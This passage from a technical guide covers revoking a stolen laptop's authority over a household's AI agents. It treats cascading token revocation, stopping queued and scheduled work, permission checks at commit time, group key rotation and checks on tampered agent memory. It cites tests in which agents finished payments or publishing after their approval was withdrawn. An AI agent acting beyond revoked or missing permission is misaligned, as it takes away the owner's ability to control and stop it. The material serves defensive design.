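If leaving a thief connected would do 100 times as much harm as interrupting a helper, the owner should cancel any grant that has more than about a 1% chance of being the thief's. An interrupted calendar helper needs only a new approval, but nobody can recall data that a thief has read.

The cut-off time is hard to choose when someone copied the key without taking the laptop, because the copying may have happened weeks earlier. The owner may have to go back to the last reliable check of the laptop, or even to the day it enrolled its current key. Such an early cut-off cancels nearly every grant below the laptop, much as a full cascade would. It still leaves the phone's and tablet's own grants from the issuer in place, so it avoids the trick of making them the laptop's recipients.

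### Draft standards for cascading revocation

The existing OAuth revocation request names one token and has no option for a cascade. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a request that names an agent. The sender must include a reason and a cascade depth, where 0 means that agent only and −1 means everything below it. The sender can also limit the revocation to certain permissions or replace it with a suspension for a set number of seconds. The reply gives the affected agents, the number of revoked tokens and any failures, which is more informative than the existing success code.

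The two depth settings correspond to "the device alone" and "everything below the device". The draft has no option to end only the permissions that have lost their last path, no field for a cut-off time, and no rule for a helper that gets permissions from two sources. Each device's agent would need a separate identifier, or the request would affect all five devices. The draft includes an error for senders without permission to revoke an agent, but it does not specify who should have that permission, and its security section contains only "TBD".

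Chen and Su of China Mobile submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It is an individual proposal dated April 27, 2026, and no IETF working group has endorsed it. Its stated expiry date, October 29, 2026, has passed, apparently without a second version, so builders should not treat it as a standard.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a later individual draft due to expire on January 29, 2027, requires a central server to invalidate a revoked token within one second and every token derived from it within five. It also recommends limiting chains to five grants. A scheduler could hold one token derived from the phone's and another derived from the laptop's, so revoking the laptop's token and those derived from it would leave the phone's in place. However, if the scheduler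 had given the thief's machine a token derived from the phone's, that machine would keep its access. The server issues every token, so it could record when each was issued, but the draft has no request to revoke tokens issued after a given time.

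## Stopping work the device has already started

By 10:26 the mail, file and payment services refuse new requests from the laptop, but work that the thief started before the revocation can continue. Suppose he used the laptop at 10:12 to schedule an email for 6 p.m. The mail service checked the laptop's permission when it accepted the email. Unless it checks again, it will send the email as scheduled, because it no longer needs the laptop's credential.

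| What the laptop left behind | Why it continues | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open connection | The service checked the token only when the laptop connected | The service closes the laptop's connections or checks every message |
| Queued task | The queue has already accepted it | The program that takes tasks off the queue checks before acting |
| Scheduled job | A timer starts it, perhaps every night | The scheduler deletes the job, and services refuse any run that has already started |
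| Callback, a call one service makes to another when something finishes | The calling service uses its own credential | The receiving service checks which device originally asked for the work |
| Reservation, such as a held train ticket | The seller keeps it for a later purchase | The seller releases it or refuses to complete the purchase |
| Payment prepared but not committed | The payment service has already approved it | The payment service checks again as it moves the money |
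| Program on the device | It needs no credential to run | The operating system ends it, if the owner still controls the device |

All of these depend on a record of which device started the work. Without one, the owner has to go through the scheduled emails by hand.

### A connection that survived a new token

An advisory that GitLab dated April 3, 2026, *Gateway device.token.rotate does not terminate active WebSocket sessions*, describes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. When someone replaced a device's token, OpenClaw's gateway left the device's existing WebSocket connections open. The flaw affected every version before 2026.3.31, which fixed it.

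If the owner had replaced the laptop's token at 10:21, the thief could not have opened a new connection with the old token. But if the laptop was already connected, he could have kept using that connection until it dropped, perhaps hours later. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, 4.2 out of 10, partly because it classes an attack as difficult, though a thief with an unlocked, connected laptop would have had little difficulty.

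To prevent this, the gateway should keep a list of each device's open connections. When the owner revokes a device, the gateway should first mark the device as revoked and then close its connections. If the gateway closed the connections first, the laptop could reconnect before it was marked as revoked.

The latest version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, makes the problem less likely. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, it removes sessions, so a server can no longer rely on a check it made when a session began. A server that needs to remember something between calls gives the client a handle, which the client includes in later requests. The server should also check the device's credential with every request, or a thief could copy the laptop's handle and use it from another machine.

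### Stopping the agent program

The owner cannot rely on stopping the program on the stolen laptop, because the thief can start it again. It is still worth stopping the programs that were working for the laptop on other machines, such as the receipt sorter on the cloud machine.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a harness, the program that runs a language model's tools, should handle a stop command. Once the harness accepts the command, it should start no new tool or model requests, withdraw any open requests for the owner's approval, and stop the agent's helpers. If approval requests stay open, the owner might approve one of the thief's actions after stopping the agent. The paper also describes a fault in which the command arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, and the harness treats the command as another failure.

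Common agent frameworks offer less than this. According to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. AutoGen can cancel some tools and end programs the agent is running, but other tools run to completion. If one of those tools is sending 200 emails, it may keep sending after the stop until all have gone out, so the owner also needs the mail service to refuse them.

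### Why cancellation is only a request

MCP lets a program cancel a request it has made to a tool. In the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the program closes the connection on which it is waiting for the response or, for a tool on the same machine, sends a cancellation notice. The protocol describes the notice as an indication that the request "should be terminated", but the notice does not prove that the tool has stopped.

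Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs, in which the server returns a task identifier and the program checks back for the result. The program can ask to cancel the task, and the server acknowledges the request with an empty reply. *Tasks* calls cancellation "cooperative", meaning that the server should stop the task if it can, but the task may still finish normally. The program has to check the task's final status to see whether it was cancelled.

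A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets one agent give tasks to another. According to the current version, quoted in *Airlock*, the receiving agent attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". The protocol has no command to cancel everything, so an owner has to list the laptop's tasks and cancel them one at a time. Google Cloud's documentation for cancelling A2A tasks, *Method*, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but a lack of updates does not show that the work has stopped.

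Even a final status of "cancelled" applies only to the task. If the task had already sent a payment request to another service, that service may still complete the payment. Sending the cancellation often prevents unnecessary work, but the services have to enforce the revocation themselves.

### Checking permission when the effect happens

A service can catch old work by checking permission again at the moment it makes a change permanent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In each, an approval did not cover what the product actually did. In one case, OpenClaw queued an action for a node and later ran it even though the operator had tightened the rules in the meantime.

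The study proposes a checker called CommitGate. Before a service commits a change, CommitGate looks for one complete justification:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on have not changed, such as the version of a file.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
- It covers this exact action, target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that is making the request.

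All five pieces of evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves an invoice for €80. The supplier then replaces it with one for €800, which the owner approves and then rejects. A service that checks separately for an approval in force and a current invoice would find both, because the approval of the €80 invoice still stands and the €800 invoice is current. But no approval for paying €800 is in force.

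The service must also make the final check and the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a revocation could arrive between the check and the change. For a payment, the service can lock the payment record, check the approval, move the money and then unlock the record.

#### Can the agent do the checking?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would stop by themselves when their permission changed. In 18 tasks, an agent read its approval, prepared a change and then submitted it. The agent had been told that it could continue only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without valid permission.

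| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. Notifying the agents clearly helped, but a notice can arrive too late. Most of Qwen's violations in that column came from runs where it submitted the change together with the preparation.

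In another test, agents were asked to fix a software bug and publish the result, but the researcher withdrew permission to publish without telling them. When the service checked only that the code was up to date, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission, it blocked every such attempt. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agents then published to a test site, which their instructions allowed.

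A service that checks permission correctly blocks every unauthorised change by definition, so it is unsurprising that none got through. More usefully, the test showed that agents could still find permitted work after a refusal. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, a delay too small to justify leaving out the check.

#### When another service holds the approval

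A payment service cannot lock an approval that another company stores. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a single-use permit for one exact payment, which the payment service uses up as it moves the money. The permit can still work after a revocation, until it expires. If it lasts ten seconds and each clock may be off by one second, the longest delay is:

permit lifetime + 2 × clock error = 10 + 2 = 12 seconds

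A permit issued just before the owner suspends the laptop at 10:21 could still release a payment almost 12 seconds later. If a payment must be stoppable immediately, the payment service would have to coordinate with the approval service at the moment it commits the payment.

A tool for agents may also lack a check that the underlying service offers. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where developers review code changes before merging them. GitHub's own interface can block a merge if the code has changed since the review. The MCP tool that Santos-Grueiro tested lacks this option, and it merged a later version that nobody had approved. He examined 20 operations across several systems, and the agent tools fully kept the relevant control in 11. A builder should compare each tool with the service's own interface before relying on it.

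### Work that has already passed the check

A request that passed a service's permission check just before the revocation may still be running. Santos-Grueiro tested this case in three widely used systems by pausing a request after the check, revoking its permission and then letting it continue.

- In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, he deleted the role that allowed a request to create a record. Kubernetes refused new requests, but the paused one still created its record in all 30 trials. Checking the permission again stopped it every time.
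- In NATS, which passes messages between programs, he deleted the stored messages. The system then showed no stored or pending messages for the program that received them. But that program was already handling one, and it published its result in all 30 trials.
- In Kafka, which stores messages on several servers, he waited until every server had applied the revocation. A request that had passed the check earlier still added its message.

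An empty queue or an updated permission list does not prove that the old work has ended. The fix in NATS was to wait for running work to finish before reporting success. That work can still have effects, but none can occur after the report, so the owner can then check what happened without worrying that something is missing.

Santos-Grueiro built a gate for Kafka that gives each request a lease when the request passes the check and ends the lease when Kafka has stored the message. After a revocation, the gate stops issuing leases under the old permission and waits for the existing ones to end, while other users' requests continue. With up-to-date reports from the servers, the wait typically lasted about 19 milliseconds after the deletion. The full version reduced the number of messages the system could handle by 15–19% in the test setup, which is a significant reduction for a busy service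 but not for a household.

Santos-Grueiro chose these systems because they work differently, so the results cannot show how common the problem is. The Kafka test also used a fixed set of servers and did not cover network partitions.

### Accounting for work across several services

Each service can close its gate and still miss a message in transit from another service. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang address this with root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, such as the laptop's grant from the issuer. It is quiescent when it can no longer cause new effects at the covered services, even if other work continues.

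Their counterexample shows why the usual signals are not enough. Suppose both the phone and the laptop can use a booking helper that runs on another company's server. At 10:12 the thief uses the laptop to reserve a train ticket and places a message in a queue that tells the helper to buy it. At 10:21 the owner receives three signs of success:

- The booking task acknowledges the cancellation.
- The issuer revokes the laptop's token.
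- The agent program on the laptop exits.

The message was already in the queue, so at 10:30 the helper reads it and buys the ticket. The owner could prevent the purchase by shutting down the helper, but this would also stop a hotel booking that the phone had requested.

#### The six steps

1. **Retire the old authority.** The issuer permanently records that the laptop's current grant has ended and stops issuing or passing on authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them.
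2. **Find the dependent work.** The system lists every task, credential, timer, queued message and reservation that is using the laptop's grant.
3. **Block it where effects happen.** Each service that can commit an effect installs a fence, a rule that refuses anything under the retired grant. If the service accepted something before the fence, it must issue a receipt for it. Each service uses the order of entries in its own log to decide which came first, so the services do not need matching clocks.
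4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own identifier. The sender records sending it, and the receiver records whether it accepted the message, refused it or let it expire. The two lists must match message by message.
5. **Move shared work to another grant.** The hotel booking can continue if the system switches it to the phone's grant, for exactly the same operation.
6. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report, and a verifier checks them together.

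Without step 4, the queue could report that it was empty just after sending the message, and the helper could report that it had no work just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but the purchase could still go ahead.

The verifier gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Meaning | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has a fence, and the reports account for all the old work | Can rely on the laptop's grant causing no new effects at these services |
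| Not quiescent | At least one piece of old work is still active, or a service accepted something it should have refused | Stops that work or moves it to another grant |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing or contradictory | Gets the evidence, or isolates the service |

If the verifier has found active work, it returns "not quiescent" even when a report is missing, because the active work is enough to decide the result. It never switches to "quiescent" only because time has passed.

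In the example, the helper installs its fence at 10:22 and refuses the thief's message at 10:30. If the helper had bought the ticket at 10:21:30, the purchase would stand and the helper would issue a receipt for it. The answer could still be "quiescent", since that describes future effects, not harm the thief has already done.

#### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested a reference implementation in 17 scenarios, and all 17 gave the expected result. The most informative ones let a separate process prepare an effect and then tried different ways to stop it:

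| Response | Scenarios | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Authority retired, but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Authority retired and fence installed | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process that started from an old copy of the record | 1 | Refused |

The effect was ready before the responses differed, so this comparison shows that the fence caused the refusal. Two other scenarios lacked a fence or the information from a service, and both correctly gave "indeterminate".

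A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut-off, and recalculated the checksums so that the files looked intact. The checker rejected all 44, so it was testing the meaning of the records as well as their checksums.

However, the implementation kept its records in a local file, and its "effects" were harmless entries in those records. It never contacted a real MCP, A2A or login service. The tests therefore support the method's logic, but they do not show that any deployed provider can install the required fence or list all its unfinished work.

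That is the main obstacle for the five devices. If an outside mail service offers neither a fence nor a full account of its unfinished work, the answer has to remain "indeterminate", because a service with nothing left to do looks the same from outside as one with a delayed callback. An owner can get better answers for payments by sending them all through a gateway that installs the fence and keeps the receipts ("Testing whether a revocation has taken effect" covers this evidence). For mail, the owner may have to inspect the scheduled messages, forwarding rules and connected apps by hand.

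### Effects that cannot be undone

Revocation does not reverse a payment or recall an email. Zhu and Wang treat compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one, as separate work that needs its own permission. If the thief used the laptop to buy a train ticket, the owner can use the phone to request a refund, but the system should not restore the laptop's authority for that purpose.

The owner should start with the receipts for everything that services accepted from the laptop after 10:00, and sort the effects into three groups:

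- **Reversible.** The owner can cancel a booking, ask for a refund or restore a deleted calendar entry.
- **Irreversible.** The owner can warn people who received a fraudulent email and replace any password that the thief read.
- **Unknown.** If a payment request timed out, the owner should ask the payment service what happened before paying again or asking for a refund. Guessing wrong could create a second error.

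Restoring the agent from a saved state can make it repeat actions it has already taken, such as sending emails or making payments. *Airlock* reports that CrewAI's replay function runs every later task again. Before restoring the agent, the owner should clear the thief's tasks from the saved state. Services should also use each request's identifier to detect repeats and refuse them.

Delaying an action before it takes effect is the best protection when the action is hard to reverse. If the payment service holds every payment to a new payee for 30 minutes, then at 10:21 it is still holding all such payments the thief has made since 10:00, and the fence can refuse them before any money moves. A one-minute hold on email would catch only emails the thief sent after 10:20. Longer holds catch more, but they also delay the owner's requests, so they suit first payments to a payee and bulk deletions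 better than everyday messages. The service must check permission again when the hold ends, or the thief's payment will still go through.

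## Replacing shared secrets and readmitting a device

At 10:40 the third vote removes the laptop, but the thief still has everything stored on it. Suppose the phone, laptop, tablet and home server share the agent's notes in encrypted form. The thief can still use the key on the laptop to decrypt any copy of the notes he obtains, because decryption happens on his own machine and no service has to approve it.

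| On the laptop | What the owner can replace | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the shared notes | The key, for notes written from now on | Every note he can open with the old key |
| SSH key, Wi-Fi password, copied API keys | Each one, wherever a machine or service accepts it | Whatever he read before the replacement |
| Share of a signing key | The other devices' shares, which makes his useless | A number that no longer helps him |
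| Stored mail and files | Nothing, except passwords that appear in them | All the contents |
| The agent's memory | Entries that he changed | The facts in it, such as account numbers |

The owner has to treat everything in the last column as disclosed. The owner should remove the laptop before changing the key to the notes, because otherwise the laptop receives the new key along with the other devices. The owner should also keep new passwords out of the shared notes until the notes have their new key.

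### Changing the key for a whole group

The four devices could arrange their keys in a tree:

```
                    root
                 /        \
         left pair        right pair
          /     \          /      \
      phone   laptop   tablet   home server
```

Every name in the tree has a key pair, and every device has all the public keys. A device has only the private keys for the names on the path from its own up to the root. The laptop therefore has three: its own, the left pair's and the root's. The devices derive the key to the notes from a secret at the root.

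1. To remove the laptop, the devices blank those three positions, which means they delete the keys there.
2. The phone creates a new root key. It needs no new key for the left pair, because it is now the only device in that pair.
3. The phone encrypts the new root key with the right pair's public key and sends it out. The tablet and home server can both decrypt it, but the laptop never had the right pair's private key.

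One encryption reaches two devices, and a larger group saves more encryptions. In a group of 1,024, one encryption reaches the 512 members in the half of the tree without the removed device, another reaches 256 of the rest, and so on down to one. Ten encryptions cover all 1,023 remaining members, while sending the key to each member separately would take 1,023. In general, the number of encryptions grows with the logarithm of the group's size, as Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues explain in *RFC 9420*.

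Blank positions make the tree less efficient, because a sender has to encrypt separately to the keys below each one until later updates fill it. If every position above the devices is blank, the sender must encrypt to each device. Five devices could manage that easily, so the tree matters mainly for large groups. For a household, the benefit of the protocols built on the tree is their rules for handling changes that happen at the same time.

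### Groups with an agreed order of changes

RFC 9420 defines Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a protocol for encrypted group chats. It divides a group's history into epochs, each with its own secret. A device proposes a change, such as removing the laptop, and a message called a Commit applies the change and starts the next epoch. A device that has received a valid proposal must send a Commit before it sends any new content, so it cannot keep encrypting new content with the old key.

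After the removal, the laptop cannot read content from later epochs, but each device is protected only once it has processed the Commit. If the home server is offline until the evening, it keeps encrypting notes with a key that the thief has. MLS devices also delete old keys, so someone who steals a device later cannot decrypt messages he recorded earlier. Deleting keys does not protect readable copies of the notes that the agent has saved to disk.

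The thief might renew the laptop's key just as the phone removes the laptop. One Commit cannot contain both changes, and Barnes and colleagues advise its sender to keep the removal. If two devices send different Commits for the same epoch, the application needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the first that the delivery server received. If the thief's Commit comes first, the phone has to repeat the removal in the next epoch, and he could try to delay it again. The delivery server can prevent this by refusing the laptop's messages once the owner suspends it at 10:21. A compromised server could instead hold back the removal.

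Removing the laptop from the tree does not revoke its identity. Some MLS groups let a device join without an invitation if it can sign with an accepted identity key, and the thief has the laptop's key. The issuer must therefore revoke that identity too. Barnes and colleagues suggest also requiring newcomers to have a separate shared secret, but the owner must replace that secret if the laptop had a copy.

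### Devices that update while offline

MLS does not suit devices that work offline for days and merge their changes later, because those devices have no agreed order of Commits. Ink & Switch's *Group Key Agreement with BeeKEM* describes Keyhive's alternative, which uses a similar tree but no central server. Removing the laptop blanks its position in the tree and every position above it. The group then has no shared key until one of the remaining devices makes an update.

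Suppose a thief renews the stolen laptop's key while the phone is removing the laptop, and neither device has received the other's change. When the devices merge the two changes, they apply the renewal first and then blank the laptop's positions, which removes the thief's new key. Backdating the renewal doesn't help him. This rule does not decide whether he may use the laptop to remove the phone at the same time, a conflict covered in "Deciding which devices may revoke others".

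Two honest devices can also renew their keys at the same time. Suppose an attacker has copied the tablet's old key, and the tablet and phone both make updates while offline. The phone has not received the tablet's new key, so it encrypts its update to the old one. If the devices kept only the phone's update, the attacker could still read the notes. BeeKEM keeps both sets of keys where they conflict. The next update skips the conflicting positions and encrypts to the newest keys below them, which excludes the attacker but takes more encryptions.

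Supporting offline work also requires devices to keep old keys. If the home server makes an update while offline, it uses the public key the phone had before the connection failed. If the phone has since changed its key, it needs the old private key to read the update. Yen's *E2EE in the Local-First Setting* describes the number of old keys a device keeps as a tradeoff between security and tolerance of such gaps. BeeKEM's current software keeps all of them, so a thief who takes a device can also open older content. If the offline server has not received the laptop's removal, it also encrypts its update to the laptop.

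In Keyhive, even a device with no old keys could read earlier content. Keyhive encrypts a document in chunks, and Ink & Switch note that opening one chunk gives access to the key for the previous one, because members need the whole document. The laptop can therefore open every chunk up to the last one it had access to.

| Situation | MLS | BeeKEM in Keyhive |
|---|---|---|
| New notes, once every device has received the removal | The laptop cannot read them | The laptop cannot read them |
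| Notes from before the removal | The thief can read what the laptop saved or still has keys for | The thief can read the whole document as it stood |
| The laptop renews its key during its removal | The Commit should keep the removal | The removal takes effect last |
| Two other devices renew their keys at once | One Commit counts, and the other device tries again | Both renewals count |

MLS is the simpler choice for the five devices because they already rely on an issuer, which could also order Commits. BeeKEM is worth its extra exposure if the devices must be able to write while disconnected, though Keyhive is still an unaudited preview.

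### Renewing the shares of a signing key

The laptop may also have a share of the group's signing key. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the key was 7, the value of the curve 7 + 2x + 3x² at x = 0. The laptop's share was 23, the value at x = 2. Ending the laptop's membership does not change its share. If the thief later obtains two of the other original shares, he can calculate the key and sign without anybody's approval.

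The remaining devices can make his share useless by moving to a new curve that hides the same key. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing.

1. Each remaining device picks a random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero. It privately sends each of the others the value at that device's position. It also publishes data that lets them check the zero, because any other starting value would change the key.
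2. Each device adds the values it has received, and its own, to its old share. Suppose the random curves add up to 5x + x². No device ever sees this total.
3. The devices make a test signature with the new shares and then delete the old ones.

| Device | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (x = 1) | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Tablet (x = 3) | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Home server (x = 4) | 63 | 36 | 99 |
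| Cloud machine (x = 5) | 92 | 50 | 142 |

With the same weights as before, the new shares on the phone, tablet and home server give 2 × 18 − 2 × 64 + 99 = 7, so the key is unchanged. The public key therefore stays the same, and no service needs an update. If the thief combines the laptop's old share with the new shares from the phone and tablet, the weights are 3 for the phone, −3 for the laptop and 1 for the tablet, and he gets 3 × 18 − 3 × 23 + 64 = 49 instead of 7.

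This protection depends on deleting the old shares. With the phone's and tablet's old shares, the thief would get 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Last night's backup may still contain them, so backups should leave out key shares. A device also can't prove to the others that it has deleted its old share. If the thief may already have three old shares, renewal is too late, and the owner has to create a new key and give every service the new public key.

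A device that is offline during the renewal keeps its old share, which doesn't work with the other devices' new ones. The other devices must jointly calculate a new share for it, and until they do, one fewer device is available to sign toward the quorum.

### Checking the agent's memory

The thief could have changed the agent's memory as well as read it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, found that agents resume from a saved conversation without checking whether anyone has altered it, so a forged entry reaches the model as if the user had written it. Scheduled tasks also persist, and the agents install skills (packages of instructions and tools) without checking a signature.

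Signing each memory entry with the laptop's key would not solve this, since the thief could use the key to sign his own entries. If a record outside the laptop shows when each entry arrived, the owner can apply the same cut-off time as for grants and set aside everything the laptop wrote to the shared notes after 10:00, along with anything another agent wrote after reading those entries. The owner should do this immediately after removing the laptop, because the phone's agent is already using those notes.

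Some harmful changes do not look like instructions. If the thief replaces a supplier's account number, the entry still looks plausible, and the agent may later pay him. Comparing the memory with a copy from before the theft would show the change. A language model should not judge the changes by itself, because it might follow the text it is inspecting. The older copy also needs checking, because, as *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out, a technically intact snapshot can contain a document that failed validation or an outdated plan.

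An inspection result should apply only to the exact contents inspected. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a project and records a clean scan. If recovery restores the old files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the malware as if it had been checked. Storing a fingerprint of the inspected memory with the approval prevents this mistake, because a restored version has a different fingerprint.

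### Readmitting the laptop

If the police return the laptop a week later, the owner should treat it as a new device. The following procedure is a suggestion that nobody has tested as a whole.

1. **Keep the old identity revoked.** Restoring it could also restore grants that the thief made. The issuer should delete any invitations to join groups that the laptop published in advance, because they contain old keys.
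2. **Install the system from scratch.** The owner erases the disk and installs the operating system and agent from a source other than the laptop. If the thief may have altered the firmware, the software that starts the machine, replacing the laptop is safer.
3. **Create a new key** on the clean laptop, as at first enrolment.
4. **Approve it again.** Three of the four remaining devices approve the new identity and its role. The laptop's own report that it is clean does not count as evidence.
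5. **Restore only inspected memory.** The owner copies over the entries that passed the check, or starts with an empty memory if the check would take too long.
6. **Share the current group secrets.** The laptop joins the notes group as a new member and, if it needs one, receives a newly calculated key share.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* formalizes this fresh start as an "independent re-root". The returning agent receives a new grant with no connection to the old one, someone outside the agent's control has to approve the grant, and old revocations stay in force. The paper is about successive versions of an agent's software, but the rule can also apply to a device.

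The paper allows a re-root only when no version in the same group, or "population", is active. If all five devices formed one population, the owner would have to stop the other four to readmit the laptop. Treating each device as its own population avoids this, but a spending limit that covers all five then has to be enforced elsewhere.

### Restored backups and cloned machines

Restoring a device from a backup made before its access was revoked also restores its old key and tokens. A service with no record of the revocation may then accept any token that has not expired.

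In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with single-use approvals. They let an agent use an approval, restored the agent to its state just before that use, and had it use the same approval for something else. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the signature, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Two attempts is a small sample, but the result follows directly from what each service stored.

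Cloning a machine creates another with the same authority. Wu and colleagues describe E2B, which rents out machines for agents and where one snapshot captures a machine's files and running programs and can start any number of copies. Snapshots remain until somebody deletes them. If the owner's cloud machine ran on E2B, every copy would start with the original's private key and permission to read the receipts.

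A restored agent can also lose track of a credential. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent obtains a credential but fails before recording it. After the restore, the agent requests another and manages only that one, while the first stays active. The owner should therefore rely on the issuer's record of credentials, not the agent's. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, similarly checks a snapshot's permissions against current ones when it starts a new copy from the snapshot, and drops any that have been revoked.

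#### A number that never goes back

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* gives each approved copy of an agent a number from a counter that only increases. Suppose the copy on the cloud machine is number 12. It is allowed to read 1,000 receipts and has read 400 when the provider restores it from a snapshot.

1. The restored copy asks the issuer for a new approval. The issuer gives it number 13, even if its software is identical to number 12's.
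2. In one indivisible step, the issuer ends number 12 and activates number 13. The new copy may read the 600 receipts that remain, not 1,000.
3. Every service checks the number against the issuer's current record. If another copy starts from the snapshot and presents number 12, the services refuse it.
4. Each number's record includes all the numbers it descends from. If the owner revokes number 12 as compromised, the services also refuse number 13, even if it was offline at the time.

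An owner who wants two copies has to divide the remaining authority between them, for example 300 receipts each. The version the researchers built is stricter and never lets two active copies have the same permission.

The researchers' prototype gave the expected decision in all 32 test cases. A rule that checked each copy separately got 29 right and missed cases such as two copies receiving the same permission. When the researchers stopped the prototype at 16 points during a replacement, it always recovered with either the old copy or the new one active, never both. But the prototype keeps its state in a local file and does not verify who is sending a request, so these tests support the rules rather than a finished system.

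The counter doesn't expose a clone before step 2. A clone that never asks for a new approval keeps the original's key and number. Both copies can work, though they share one allowance because the issuer counts by number. A builder can expose the clone by issuing a new number with every token renewal, so that whichever copy renews second presents an old number. The issuer can't tell which copy is genuine, so it should suspend both and ask the owner.

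The issuer's backup is the most dangerous to restore. Suppose the issuer's log has reached entry 41, which records the laptop's removal, and a disk failure forces the owner to restore a copy that ends at entry 38. The restore makes the laptop a member again and also sets the counter back. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of a similar fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, where a single-use token reappeared after a restore.

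To prevent this, each service can remember the highest entry number it has received and refuse anything from an issuer that presents a lower number. The issuer must then recover entries 39 to 41 from the services or an outside copy of the log before it grants or renews anything. A counter in a secure chip can also show that entries are missing, but it cannot restore them, so the owner still needs a copy of the log that the issuer's backup does not overwrite.

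## Testing whether a revocation has taken effect

At 10:21 the phone shows that the issuer has suspended the laptop. This message accurately describes the issuer's record, but the thief's next request goes to the mail service, which may still accept it. To check whether the suspension has worked, the owner needs evidence from the gateways that accept or refuse requests, and from the mailbox, folders and accounts that those requests would change.

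### Six stages of a revocation

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path from the issuer's record of a revocation to the point where the revoked authority has no more effects into six stages. In the paper's system, the issuer sends each revocation event to receivers, machines that each pass it on to several gateways. The gateways check an agent's requests before any tool carries them out. (The section "Getting a revocation to every service: expiry, lookup and notification" explains revocation events.)

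| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No gateway has the information yet |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed event in its outgoing queue | The event may never leave |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the event | The receiver may lose it before storing it |
| C3 | A receiver has checked the event's signature and stored it | The receiver may fail to pass it on |
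| C4 | Every gateway has stored the denial and issued a receipt for it | A gateway may still let a request through, for example over an old connection |
| C5 | No action that the revocation should have stopped took effect during a set period | An action may follow later, or pass through a gateway that nobody listed |

A revocation counts as complete only if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on a list drawn up beforehand. The stages between C0 and C4 help to locate a fault. Both C4 and C5 are required because a gateway can issue a receipt and still have a bug, and an absence of effects is weak evidence if nobody tried to cause any.

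### Why a stored event is not enough

Liu and colleagues prove that no program can confirm completion from evidence that ends at C3. Their argument compares two runs:

- Both receivers store the event and pass it on. Every gateway refuses the laptop.
- Both receivers store the event, but the link from one receiver to one gateway fails. That gateway still accepts the laptop, and one of the thief's requests takes effect.

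The evidence up to C3 is identical in the two runs, so a program that reads only that evidence must give the same answer for both. If it answers "complete", it is wrong about the second run, and if it never does, it cannot confirm the first. Better software for reading the receivers' records would not help, because the runs differ only after those records end.

The proof allows an exception for systems with stronger guarantees, such as gateways that refuse requests unless they have recent confirmation. Five-minute tokens have the same effect, provided every gateway checks the expiry time and has an accurate clock. A drill can test both assumptions.

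### An experiment with 16 machines

Liu and colleagues rented 16 machines from Amazon to show the gap in a running system. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source login server), its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the requests, and a program that created the fault. Receiver A served gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B served gateways 5 to 8.

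The test used 225 calls, 112 of which would create a file and 113 of which would add a row to a database. The researchers assigned the calls to the gateways in rotation, so 113 went through receiver A's gateways and 112 through receiver B's. They then ran 30 blocks, each with three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** The researchers created a login session and ended it, which made Keycloak send a revocation event. Both receivers passed the event on, and the program tried all 225 calls.
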